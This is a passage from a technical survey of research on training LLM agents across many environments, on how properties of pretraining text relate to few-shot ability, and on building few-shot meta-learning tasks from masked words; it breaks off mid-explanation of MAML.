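The firm's developer could broaden this training by adding tasks in the same database, such as finding every lease that expires next year, or by adding environments, such as a court filing system with its own commands and deadlines. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper by Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), defines an environment as the possible states, the available actions, the rules by which actions change the state, the possible observations, the process that produces them, and the feedback. It defines a task as a goal, a set of constraints, a starting condition and a success check within one environment. A copy of the database with different contracts therefore provides new tasks but is not a new environment.

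A new environment must also differ in a way the agent can detect. Zhang and colleagues imagine running the same policies in two environments and comparing the resulting records of actions, observations and feedback. If the records don't differ under any policy, the two count as one environment, even if their code differs.

In practice, researchers can disagree about whether an experiment added tasks or environments. Zhang and colleagues say that EnvScaler, a system that automatically builds databases with tools to operate on them, adds environments. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), classes it as adding scenarios within one shared type of environment.

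### Transfer within and between environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. The model buys a product that fits a description (WebShop), answers questions using a search engine (SearchQA), plays a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft), does household chores (ALFWorld) and moves through a grid world (BabyAI). Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averaged over eight attempts at each task.

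The first test kept the environment fixed and changed the difficulty. Xi and colleagues split the tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the 7-billion-parameter model did on them before training. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks. Across the five environments, training on easy tasks raised scores on hard tasks by an average of 40 points, compared with 45 for training on hard tasks. Gains were smallest in SearchQA, where the score on hard questions rose from 10.4 to 21.1 after training on easy questions and to 27.0 after training on hard ones.

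In the second test, each model trained in one environment and then attempted the other four. The table gives the changes in score for the larger model.

| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 |

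The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in the others, while the smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points. Across the 20 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment, the larger model improved in 15 and declined in five. About 60% of its net improvement came from tests in BabyAI, where training in any other environment helped. The average change was close to zero in SearchQA and slightly negative in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues think transfer to these two environments was poor because both check commands strictly and give sparse feedback. ALFWorld, for instance, returns only "Nothing happens." after any invalid command.

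Transfer seems to depend on the habits a model learns in its training environment. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, and both environments reward short, specific searches. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI can show the model the valid actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the model came to rely on this list, which WebShop does not provide.

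The third test trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. Most models kept nearly all of what they had learned in the first environment. For example, a model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the second stage. Xi and colleagues conclude that these models matched or exceeded models trained only in the second environment, but in 15 of the 20 pairs the model trained in both scored lower there, and the average shortfall was 2.3 points.

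Across the 20 pairs of training environments, the average gain in the three environments left out of training was 3.8 points, barely more than the 3.4 points from training in one environment. The order of training often mattered more. For example, training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order.

Xi and colleagues also trained a model on a random mixture of tasks from all five environments, and it scored comparably to one trained on the five in sequence. This result is useful to a developer who wants one model for several known environments. Because training used all five environments, the experiment could not test whether mixing helps in a new one.

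### Predicting which environments transfer best

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, looked for properties that predict whether training in one environment will improve or harm performance in another, which would help developers choose training environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

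The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the experiments started from two models with extra training. The first had a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second also had supervised training on expert demonstrations in SciWorld and on the model's own rollouts in ALFWorld and WebShop. Only the second could then learn SciWorld by reinforcement learning.

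When training started from the second model, reinforcement learning in any one environment lowered the success rate in all the others, by 4.4 points on average. Xi and colleagues, by contrast, mostly found small gains. The two studies used different base models, and the preparatory training may have given the second model more ability to lose. Liu and colleagues were therefore comparing how much of the model's existing ability each training environment preserved.

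They measured the richness of state information by the average number of characters in the text describing a state, and planning complexity by the average number of steps in a rollout, counting each failed rollout as 50 steps, the maximum. To compare environments, they ranked the trained models on each unseen environment and added up the ranks, so a lower total means better transfer. The table gives the results from the second starting model.

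| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per rollout | Gain in the training environment | Sum of ranks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that richness and planning complexity are both associated with better transfer, but do not give a correlation coefficient. The rank correlation with transfer is 0.4 for richness and 0.6 for planning complexity, where 1 is a perfect match. With only four environments, an unrelated property would have a correlation of at least 0.4 38% of the time, and of at least 0.6 21% of the time.

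The measure of planning complexity also depends on the model. Because failures count as 50 steps, it mostly reflects how often the starting model fails. It ranks the four environments in the same order as their failure rates, so it cannot separate tasks that need long plans from tasks that are hard for other reasons.

The ranking may instead reflect how much each model improved in its training environment, which fits it better than either property does. Models that improved less there tended to lose less elsewhere, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Liu and colleagues tested this by training longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68 points, more than ALFWorld's 61. Sokoban's sum of ranks, where lower is better, rose from 5 to 6 but stayed below ALFWorld's 8. Longer training in SciWorld raised its sum from 3 to 5. Learning more in one environment therefore seems to hurt performance elsewhere,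 but this does not account for the whole difference. Results from the first starting model add further doubt, because there ALFWorld, which has the least text per state, tied with Sokoban for the best transfer.

These comparisons cannot isolate a cause because the environments differ in many ways at once. The five that Xi and colleagues studied differ in whether they give partial rewards, check commands strictly, list valid actions, require outside knowledge and present observations in a structured form. With more properties than environments, many combinations of properties could explain the same results. More random seeds would make each score more precise but would not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative.

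They therefore also changed one environment at a time. In about half the rollouts, they added irrelevant text to what the model saw, such as a description of a monitor in an ALFWorld room showing a random shopping page, but kept the goals, commands and rewards the same. With the second starting model, the extra text raised the combined success rate in unseen environments by 7% for ALFWorld, 33% for WebShop and 6% for Sokoban. With the first, the gains calculated from the published success rates are 20%, 22% and 30%, although the paper reports 33%, 36% and 43%.

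This is better evidence than the ranking, since the rest of the environment did not change. However, the added text made the observations more varied as well as longer, so the benefit may come from variety rather than length. The added text also reversed only part of the decline, and in all six cases the combined success rate in unseen environments was still lower than before reinforcement learning.

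Broader supervised training reduced later forgetting in the environments it covered but increased it in Sokoban, which it left out. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, the first starting model's success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while that of the second model, which had trained on WebShop rollouts in its supervised stage, fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, the second model's success rate in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, but the first model's did not fall.

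### Increasing the number of environments

Four or five environments are too few to show how generalisation changes with their number, and building more by hand is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore have language models write the tools, databases and checks. In *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the system tests each tool, then builds tasks by linking tools that depend on one another and checks that each task can be solved. Models trained in these environments improved on τ²-Bench and VitaBench, two tests of multi-turn tool use in settings absent from training. Training on more domains, such as different kinds of business, improved generalisation even when the total number of tasks was fixed.

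In an earlier project, *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected over 30,000 existing programming functions and grouped those with similar parameters into more than 1,000 domains. A language model then wrote a database for each domain and code for each function. They then trained models with supervised learning on successful conversations between an agent and a simulated user. A model with 30 billion weights improved from 26.3 to 55.3 on the telecommunications part of τ²-Bench and from 58.8 to 70.2 on the retail part.

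Fang and colleagues did not train on smaller sets of domains, so their results do not show how performance depends on the number of domains. Their second training stage also specialised the models in target domains, so some of the gain may come from a closer match to the tests. The environments they generated for the domains of τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-Bench, closely resembled the benchmark's own code. The improvement from 74.2 to 81.5 on the Chinese version of ACEBench, another test of tool use, is better evidence of transfer, although that test covers the same kind of work in another language.

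Two other projects report that scores rise with the number of environments. *Agent-World* (2026) used reinforcement learning in up to 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools and measured the average score on parts of three outside benchmarks. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) found steady improvement as the number of simulated training apps increased from 240 to 969, but it tested on new apps from the same generator, which is easier than testing on software built by someone else.

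The most controlled comparison comes from supervised training. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, had a language model write 64 apps, each with its own database and set of functions. They then trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections from 458,752 tasks. The models learned to copy a stronger model's solutions, because running reinforcement learning for every selection would have taken too much compute. They tested the models on AppWorld, an outside benchmark of tasks across nine everyday apps, and on four new apps of their own.

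The best way to divide a fixed number of tasks among apps depended on the total. With 512 tasks, models trained on eight apps with 64 tasks each did better than models trained on more apps with fewer tasks each. From 4,096 tasks upwards, 64 apps were clearly best. Above 4,096 training examples, giving each instruction four different starting databases worked better than writing four times as many instructions. The error bound from the mathematical work on tasks of any form similarly implies that both the number of tasks and the number of examples of each should increase as the budget grows.

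Szot and colleagues summarise the results in a formula for the score, which runs from 0 for the untrained model to 1 for the best result observed:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A · S · D)) · σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

A is the number of apps, T the number of instructions per app, S the number of starting databases per instruction, and D the amount of data in each database, including irrelevant records. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first factor sets the upper limit, and the second determines how close the model gets to it as T grows. When fitted to the runs that used less compute, the formula predicted the results of the quarter that used the most with an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks.

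Because of the logarithm, going from 32 to 64 apps adds as much inside the first factor as going from one to two. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes diminishing returns from simply adding more varied environments.

The practical gain from a better mix was modest. Szot and colleagues compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. The first had 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each. The second had 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four starting databases per instruction and more irrelevant data. On the two outside benchmarks not used to fit the formula, models trained on the second set scored 1.2 to 3.9 points higher, depending on the benchmark and model size. On one of these benchmarks, the largest model did slightly worse after training on either set than it did without this training. Because the two sets differed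 in several ways, the gain cannot be attributed to the number of apps alone.

Spreading training over many hard environments could work less well in reinforcement learning than these supervised curves suggest. In supervised training, the model has a solution to learn from on every task, but under GRPO a task in an unfamiliar environment has no effect until at least one rollout succeeds.

### What the number of environments leaves out

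Several projects that built their own environments tested models on BFCL, an external benchmark of function calling. *EnvFactory* (2026) built 85 environments, *EnvScaler* (2026) around 200 and *Agent World Model* 1,000. The table lists BFCL success rates that Szot and colleagues compiled for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters from one family, along with the result for their own 64 apps.

| Training environments | Number | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
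|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.5 | 41.3 |
| Szot and colleagues | 64 | 50.5 | 55.6 |
| *EnvFactory* | 85 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| *EnvScaler* | About 200 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
| *Agent World Model* | 1,000 | 40.8 | 42.3 |

Among the trained models with 4 billion weights, the score falls as the number of environments rises. The projects also differ in their training methods, number of tasks and quality of checks, so this trend does not mean that extra environments do harm. Szot and colleagues trained on far more tasks than the others. The definition of an environment also varies between projects. The median app of Szot and colleagues has 144 functions, whereas *Agent-World* averages about ten tools per environment.

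The number of environments therefore means little unless we also know how large they are, how they differ and how many tasks each contains. The number of prompts, such as the one for Apertus 1.5, is even less informative, because the prompts could cover many sets of rules and tools or only a few.

### The argument for more environments

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need practice in many environments to cope with new ones, and that more tasks in a single environment cannot replace this. Let V(E) be the agent's average score on tasks in environment E after a given number of steps to adapt. Adding training tasks in one environment E₀ raises V(E₀), but a user who will use the agent in many environments cares about the average of V(E) over all of them. Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch as the average of |V(E) − V(E₀)|. If the law firm's agent scores 0.9 in the contract database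 (E₀) but would score 0.3 in the filing system and 0.5 in the calendar, the mismatch over those two is (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5.

This shows that adding tasks in one environment can leave a gap, but not that adding environments closes it. Xi and colleagues found that practice on easy tasks transferred well to hard tasks in the same environment but poorly to other environments, which supports the first point. Their results give little support to the second, because training in two environments helped in the remaining three barely more than training in one did. Two environments may not be enough, just as small pools of tasks were not enough in the regression experiments.

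The larger experiments do favour more environments, at least when there are thousands of tasks to spread among them. But in the formula of Szot and colleagues, doubling the number of starting databases per instruction raises the ceiling as much as doubling the number of apps. By the definitions of Zhang and colleagues, a new starting database is a new task in an existing environment. The formula uses a single constant for both, so it does not prove that they are equally valuable. Still, its accurate predictions suggest that variety within an environment can provide some of the benefit that the position paper attributes to new environments.

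Training in a single environment can also be enough when it resembles the target. In *Corecraft*, Mehta (2026) trained a large open model, GLM 4.6, in one detailed simulation of customer support, with tasks and scoring criteria written by experts. The pass rate on held-out tasks in the simulation rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Scores also rose by 7.4% on the retail part of τ²-Bench, which involves similar work, and by 4.5% on a part of BFCL. Mehta credits the quality and realism of the environment as well as its diversity.

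Zhang and colleagues accept much of this objection. They agree that careful expert design is often the fastest way to make a good environment, and that adding tasks to one environment may be enough when the agent will always work with the same tools and rules. Their claim concerns agents that must adapt when the rules change. A law firm that will only use one contract database could reasonably spend its whole budget on tasks in that database, but this would not be reasonable for a company that sells the same agent to many firms with different software.

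## Studies of which pretraining text produces few-shot ability

Developers design environments and instruction sets to train models. Most of a model's training text was written for other purposes, but it also contains tasks.

### Tasks that nobody wrote as tasks

A recipe site gives each oven temperature in Celsius and then in Fahrenheit, and a glossary at the end of a lease gives each legal term and then its meaning. The later entries follow the same rule as the earlier ones, so next-token prediction rewards a model for using the earlier entries to predict the later ones. For example, the model can use the first four temperature pairs to predict the Fahrenheit figure in the fifth recipe, much as it would use four worked examples in a prompt. Bilingual phrase lists and trivia pages are even closer to the few-shot format.

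Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in-context learning is a predictable result of ordinary pretraining. On their account, a model's in-context performance on any task depends mathematically on the collection of tasks in its pretraining text. They focus on tasks from the training distribution, so their argument does not show how models handle tasks outside it.

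Researchers cannot simply count the tasks in pretraining text, because one passage can belong to several. If a lease lists the rent for 2024, 2025 and 2026, predicting the last figure could involve copying a format, continuing a series or calculating an annual increase. Researchers have instead studied how few-shot accuracy relates to the training text. Some changed the text and measured the effect on accuracy, which can show cause. Others compared a finished model's successes with properties of its training text, which shows only correlation.

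Most work on this question builds on a few papers published between 2022 and 2024. The language models they studied are now old and had at most about 7 billion parameters. Later papers have tested parts of the early findings, but few have retrained a model from scratch on altered text.

### Clustered and rare items

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied two features of language. Words are bursty, meaning they occur in clusters. For example, "subletting" is rare overall but appears many times in a document about subletting. Word frequencies are also skewed, with a few very common words and many rare ones. To vary these features separately, the researchers replaced words with handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets.

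Each training sequence gave a small transformer eight labelled characters and a ninth to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could also copy its label from earlier in the sequence. The few-shot test used two characters absent from training, with four examples of each and newly assigned labels, so the model could find the answer only in the examples. Guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

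Few-shot accuracy rose with the share of bursty sequences. It also rose as the number of characters grew from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and mirroring the originals. Giving a character different labels in different sequences also raised accuracy. As few-shot accuracy rose, the models got worse at recalling labels from training. This trade-off resembles the one between generalising and memorising solutions in regression. Some models first learned from context and later shifted towards using memorised labels.

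Chan and colleagues then varied the skew. The probability of drawing a character was proportional to 1/x^α, where x is its frequency rank. With α = 0, all characters were equally common and the model learned only from context. Raising α weakened in-context learning and strengthened memory for the ten most common characters. At α = 1, which is close to the skew of natural languages, the model did well at both. With 12,800 characters and α = 1, the ten most common make up about 29% of all appearances, while thousands of others remain too rare to memorise.

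Because Chan and colleagues controlled the training data, their results show a causal effect, but only for labelled images. Using more characters also made each one rarer, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of number and rarity. The same data produced no in-context learning in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, so the data alone cannot explain the ability.

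In a later theoretical study, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) compare distributions in which extreme tasks are more or less common. More extreme tasks help a model identify the right task when the test differs from training, but they worsen generalisation when training data are scarce. Experiments on simulated random processes supported both predictions. The second is consistent with Turnbull and Simon's finding that models memorised sooner when trained on regression pools with more extreme tasks. An extreme task is not the same as an infrequent character, however, so this work extends the experiments of Chan and colleagues rather than repeating them.

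### Comparing sources of text

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, trained separate 1.3-billion-parameter models on different parts of a Korean corpus. They tested each model few-shot on labelling film reviews, answering questions about a passage and sorting news headlines by topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the first two tests and an F1 score for the third, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

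| Training text | Tokens (billions) | Film reviews | Passage questions | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 150 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 150 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Online communities | 82.5 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| News | 73.1 | 50.7 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
| Question-and-answer site | 27.0 | 54.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 | 53.8 | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| Question-and-answer site and encyclopedias | 28.7 | 59.2 | 42.1 | 42.8 |
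| Online communities and news | 150 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| No model, always the most common label | – | 50.4 | 0 | 8.3 |

The model trained on blogs nearly matched the one trained on everything, while the news model was at chance on film reviews. A model trained on both encyclopedias and the question-and-answer site answered 42.1% of the passage questions, against 0.7% and 4.9% for models trained on each alone. Shin and colleagues link this to multi-task learning, because predicting more varied text involves more kinds of task. But combining community sites with news did not help, so a variety of sources is not enough in itself.

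The amount of text did not fully determine few-shot performance either. A model trained on 5.9 billion tokens from five small datasets (news, other writing, speech, web pages and messages) scored 30.2% on questions about a passage, while one trained on fourteen times as much community text scored 3.1%. Quantity still mattered within a source. Cutting the blog text from 54 to 27 billion tokens reduced the score on passage questions from 49.1% to 10.9%, though the score on film reviews fell only from 83.1% to 80.3%.

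Pretraining on text about the same subject as the test helped zero-shot performance more than few-shot performance. The news model scored 48.0 on news topics without examples, compared with 42.8 for the model trained on all sources. With examples, the news model scored only 14.4. Adding news to encyclopedias and question-and-answer text raised the zero-shot score from 37.7 to 51.9 but lowered the few-shot score from 42.8 to 27.5. Pretraining on text that matches a test's subject therefore does not necessarily produce few-shot ability.

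Since Shin and colleagues trained each model separately, the differences must come from the text, apart from chance variation between runs. The study cannot show which property of the text is responsible, because blogs differ from news in topic, style, layout and much else. The community-site model hardly learned from examples, although it was second best of the seven single-source models at predicting mixed text, so low pretraining loss does not guarantee few-shot ability.

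### Finding helpful passages

In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) looked for individual passages that support few-shot ability, which is more precise than comparing whole sources. They searched 2.5 million passages, about 3% of the pretraining data for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta with 6.7 billion weights. They calculated the change to the weights that would improve the model's few-shot answers on a chosen task, and the change that training on each passage would produce. They kept the 400 passages whose changes were most similar to it, updated the model, and repeated the search up to five times.

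Training the original model briefly on the selected passages, fewer than 2,000 in all, raised its few-shot accuracy on spam detection to 64.7%, compared with 46.6% after the same amount of training on random passages. On film reviews, accuracy was 83.2% with the selected passages and 75.9% with random ones. Two of the other four tasks improved by about two points, and two did not improve. Passages chosen for one task often helped with others, and zero-shot accuracy did not rise on most tasks, so the passages mainly improved the model's use of examples. The gains are probably somewhat inflated because Han and colleagues reported the best of the five rounds for each test.

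The selected passages were no closer in subject to the test tasks than random ones, which agrees with the Korean results. They contained more rare words, and the earlier parts of a passage helped less than usual in predicting the later parts. Han and colleagues suggest that such passages train a model to pick out the relevant part of a long context. They showed experimentally that training on the passages improves the model, but they did not test this explanation by training a model on text chosen for its rare words or difficult contexts. These features may therefore only accompany whatever makes the passages useful.

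### Removing parallel phrases

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, tested a specific proposal about the useful feature. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later, "infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained a small model for one step on the earlier phrase and measured the effect on the last word or word piece of the later one:

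strength = log p(last token of the later phrase, after the step) − log p(the same token, before the step)

If the step raises the probability of "2013" from 0.10 to 0.15, the strength is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A high strength suggests that the two phrases are examples of the same task.

In the strongest pairs, they then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, and continued pretraining four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion weights) on the altered text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table gives the average fall in accuracy above chance, relative to models that continued pretraining on unaltered text.

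| Tokens replaced with random ones | Relative fall in few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same number, chosen at random | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text but are not in parallel structures | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures other than exact repetitions | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

The drop varied with model size. Accuracy above chance fell by 52% in the model with 345 million weights (from 34.8 to 16.7 points) and by 38% in the largest (from 38.7 to 24.0). Larger models might depend less on these phrases, though four old models are too few to establish a trend.

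After fine-tuning on 128 examples of a task, models reached nearly the same accuracy whether the noise had been applied to parallel structures or random tokens (62.4% and 62.1% for the largest model). The models could still learn the tasks through fine-tuning, but had lost some of their ability to learn them from a prompt. Accuracy on copying fell by 82% even when the researchers left exact repetitions in place, so training on other kinds of pattern seems to support copying.

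This is the most direct intervention on natural text among the early studies, but the models had already learned to use examples before the experiment began. Random endings on predictable phrases remove practice, and they also teach a model that earlier text is a poor guide to later text. The result shows that a model can lose much of its few-shot ability in this way. This makes it likely, but does not prove, that parallel phrases created the ability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the diversity of these structures is crucial. They found many types, including a basketball player's name followed by a playing position, but never varied the number of types while holding the number of phrases fixed.

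### Interventions during early training

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) came closer to observing the ability as it forms. They studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. They estimated how much each training sample strengthened these heads in models of 14 to 160 million weights. They then retrained the models through the period in which the heads form, either ignoring the most influential samples, which made up at most 10% of the data, or showing them twice.

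The samples with the most influence on the attention heads were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and meaningless repeated strings. Leaving these samples out of training made the heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form earlier, while the same changes to random samples had almost no effect. A general measure of in-context learning, the fall in prediction loss between the start of a text and its 500th token, changed correspondingly.

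These experiments confirm that repeated patterns in ordinary text speed up in-context learning. They count against the idea that it depends on a few special documents, because models trained with and without the influential samples ended at similar levels. Induction heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in the critical period. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads develop steadily from the whole corpus, and that the best samples only speed up the process.

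Artificial text built from the same patterns also strengthened the heads, by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. With up to 50,000 added samples, it worked better than the natural samples it imitated, but at 100,000 it worked worse. The researchers attribute this to the limited variety of the artificial patterns. If they are right, diversity mattered more as the amount of data grew, but they did not test this by generating more patterns. Their measure of in-context learning also covers ordinary prediction, so a model could improve on it without getting better at few-shot tasks.

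### Putting related documents together

If a model learns most from text that follows relevant text, a developer might improve its few-shot ability by reordering the training documents. Standard pretraining fills each training sequence with random documents. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) describes a method that instead searches the corpus for related documents and places them in the same sequence, leaving the rest of training unchanged. Chen, Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that joining related text improves in-context learning.

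Newer work supports the general idea, with conditions. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) tested whether models could combine facts from separate documents. Putting documents in one sequence helped, but only if the model could attend across documents and the groupings changed on each pass through the data. Repeating the same groupings worked worse than training on each document alone. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, generated synthetic textbooks and compared whole books with the same text split into separate sections. Whole books gave a mean gain of 1.02 points. Joining sections from different books did worse than keeping each book together, so length alone does not explain the benefit.

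Neither study was designed to measure few-shot learning, and a gain of one point is much smaller than the differences between Korean sources. But both studies keep the content fixed and change only its arrangement, which the comparison of sources could not do. Developers can also arrange text to create a chosen task. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) places a document and its translation in one sequence, so the model can use the first when it predicts the second. Finding related documents in an ordinary corpus requires searching all of it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) avoids this search by joining synthetic texts that come from the same original.

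### How often a test's terms occur in the corpus

Representativeness can also concern single words and numbers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and a public training corpus. They counted how often each number occurred in the corpus, then tested the model on multiplication, addition and converting units of time. They defined the performance gap as accuracy on questions with the most frequent 10% of terms minus accuracy on those with the least frequent 10%.

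With two examples in the prompt, the model answered 35.9% of multiplication questions correctly, and the gap was 77.6 points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. The model did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the corpus. Converting decades to years was an exception, as the model got every question right with 16 examples and the gap was zero. A generalising solution would produce this result, but adding a zero to a number is a very easy rule.

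Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. They did not change how often a number appeared and retrain the model. Frequent numbers below 100 also tend to be small or round, and 20 is easier to multiply by than 87 for reasons unrelated to the corpus. The gap shows that average arithmetic accuracy can hide a strong dependence on particular numbers, but it does not show that frequency caused that dependence.

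Later work extends the correlation from a model's answers to its internal representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as a country and its currency, and scored how well a linear formula captured each relation in the model. The score correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms occurred together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the first term and 0.59 for the second. Two models with 6 and 7 billion weights needed far fewer joint occurrences to reach a high score than one with 1 billion, though three models are too few to establish an effect of size. This evidence is also observational.

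*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) trained two copies of a model with 3 billion weights on the same 20,000 additions of six-digit numbers. One copy saw each addition as a separate exercise with an instruction, an input and a response, and the other saw all of them joined into one long text. The first improved more at in-context learning on sums of six to ten digits. Since the additions were identical, the difference came from how they were presented. The cause could be the exercise format or the number of training contexts, because the first copy saw many separate contexts and the second saw only one.

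Pretraining text on related subjects did not improve few-shot accuracy in Korean, but frequent terms went with higher accuracy in arithmetic. These findings may concern different parts of the problem, which would make them compatible. A model has to work out the task from the examples and then carry it out, and the fine-tuning results of Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining text can affect the first step without the second. If so, varied parallel phrases would help a model recognise that the task is multiplication, while familiar numbers would help it get the product right. No experiment has varied both the parallel phrases and the frequency of numbers in the same corpus.

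### Tracing outputs to training text

Researchers can now search public training corpora for the sources of a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for exact matches to what a model wrote, which makes it fast but limits what it can find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. On stretches longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the match. Exact matching is even less suited to tracing few-shot ability, since a model can learn a rule from a thousand glossaries without repeating a phrase from any of them.

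Attribution methods, which estimate each document's effect on the model, can find influences that share no wording with the output. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes reasoning to text that shows how to carry out a procedure, whereas Razeghi and colleagues focused on term counts. Confirming an estimated influence still requires a training experiment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which looks for the pretraining text behind a harmful behaviour, describes its evidence as correlational. The models' corpora were not public, so the researchers searched a similar one, and they lacked the resources to retrain a model without the suspect documents.

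Even a correct attribution may not show a developer which text to add. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that have most influenced a model so far need not be the best ones to train it on next. In the experiments on induction heads, for example, repetitive files sped up the learning of an ability that the model would have acquired from the rest of the corpus anyway.

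## Few-shot training tasks built from masked words

Glossaries and lists of temperatures contain unplanned few-shot exercises, but researchers can also make such exercises deliberately from any text by hiding words. Bansal, Jha and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Natural Language Classification Tasks* and called the resulting exercises subset masked language modelling tasks. They wanted to prepare a model for fine-tuning on a few examples, so most of the results below concern fine-tuning rather than prompting.

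### Building a task

A program builds a task in five steps:

1. Choose N words at random from a vocabulary.
2. For each word, collect several sentences that contain it.
3. Replace the word with a blank in all of its sentences.
4. Number the N groups of sentences in a random order, and discard the words.
5. Show the model some sentences from each group with their numbers, and ask which group each remaining sentence belongs to.

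Suppose N is 2 and the words are "capital" and "engine":

| Sentence | Group |
|---|---|
| Nairobi is the ____ of Kenya. | 1 |
| The king moved his ____ to the coast. | 1 |
| Mechanics replaced the ____ overnight. | 2 |
| The ____ stalled on the hill. | 2 |
| Lima is the ____ of Peru. | ? |

The answer is 1. If the program draws the same two words again, it may swap the group numbers, making the answer 2. A model that had memorised "sentences about capital cities belong to group 1" would be right only half the time, or a quarter of the time with four words. To do better, it has to read the labelled sentences.

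Ordinary labelled datasets lack this protection. In a collection of film reviews, "favourable" always means the same thing, so a model can learn to judge reviews directly and ignore the examples it receives. There are also few such datasets, whereas a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ subsets of four words, each of which defines a task.

### The inner and outer training loops

Bansal and colleagues trained on these tasks with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a 2017 method that rehearses fine-tuning many times. In each rehearsal, an inner loop fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on a task's labelled examples. An outer loop then tests this copy on other sentences from the task and changes the original model so that the next rehearsal goes better. With one inner step, the two updates are

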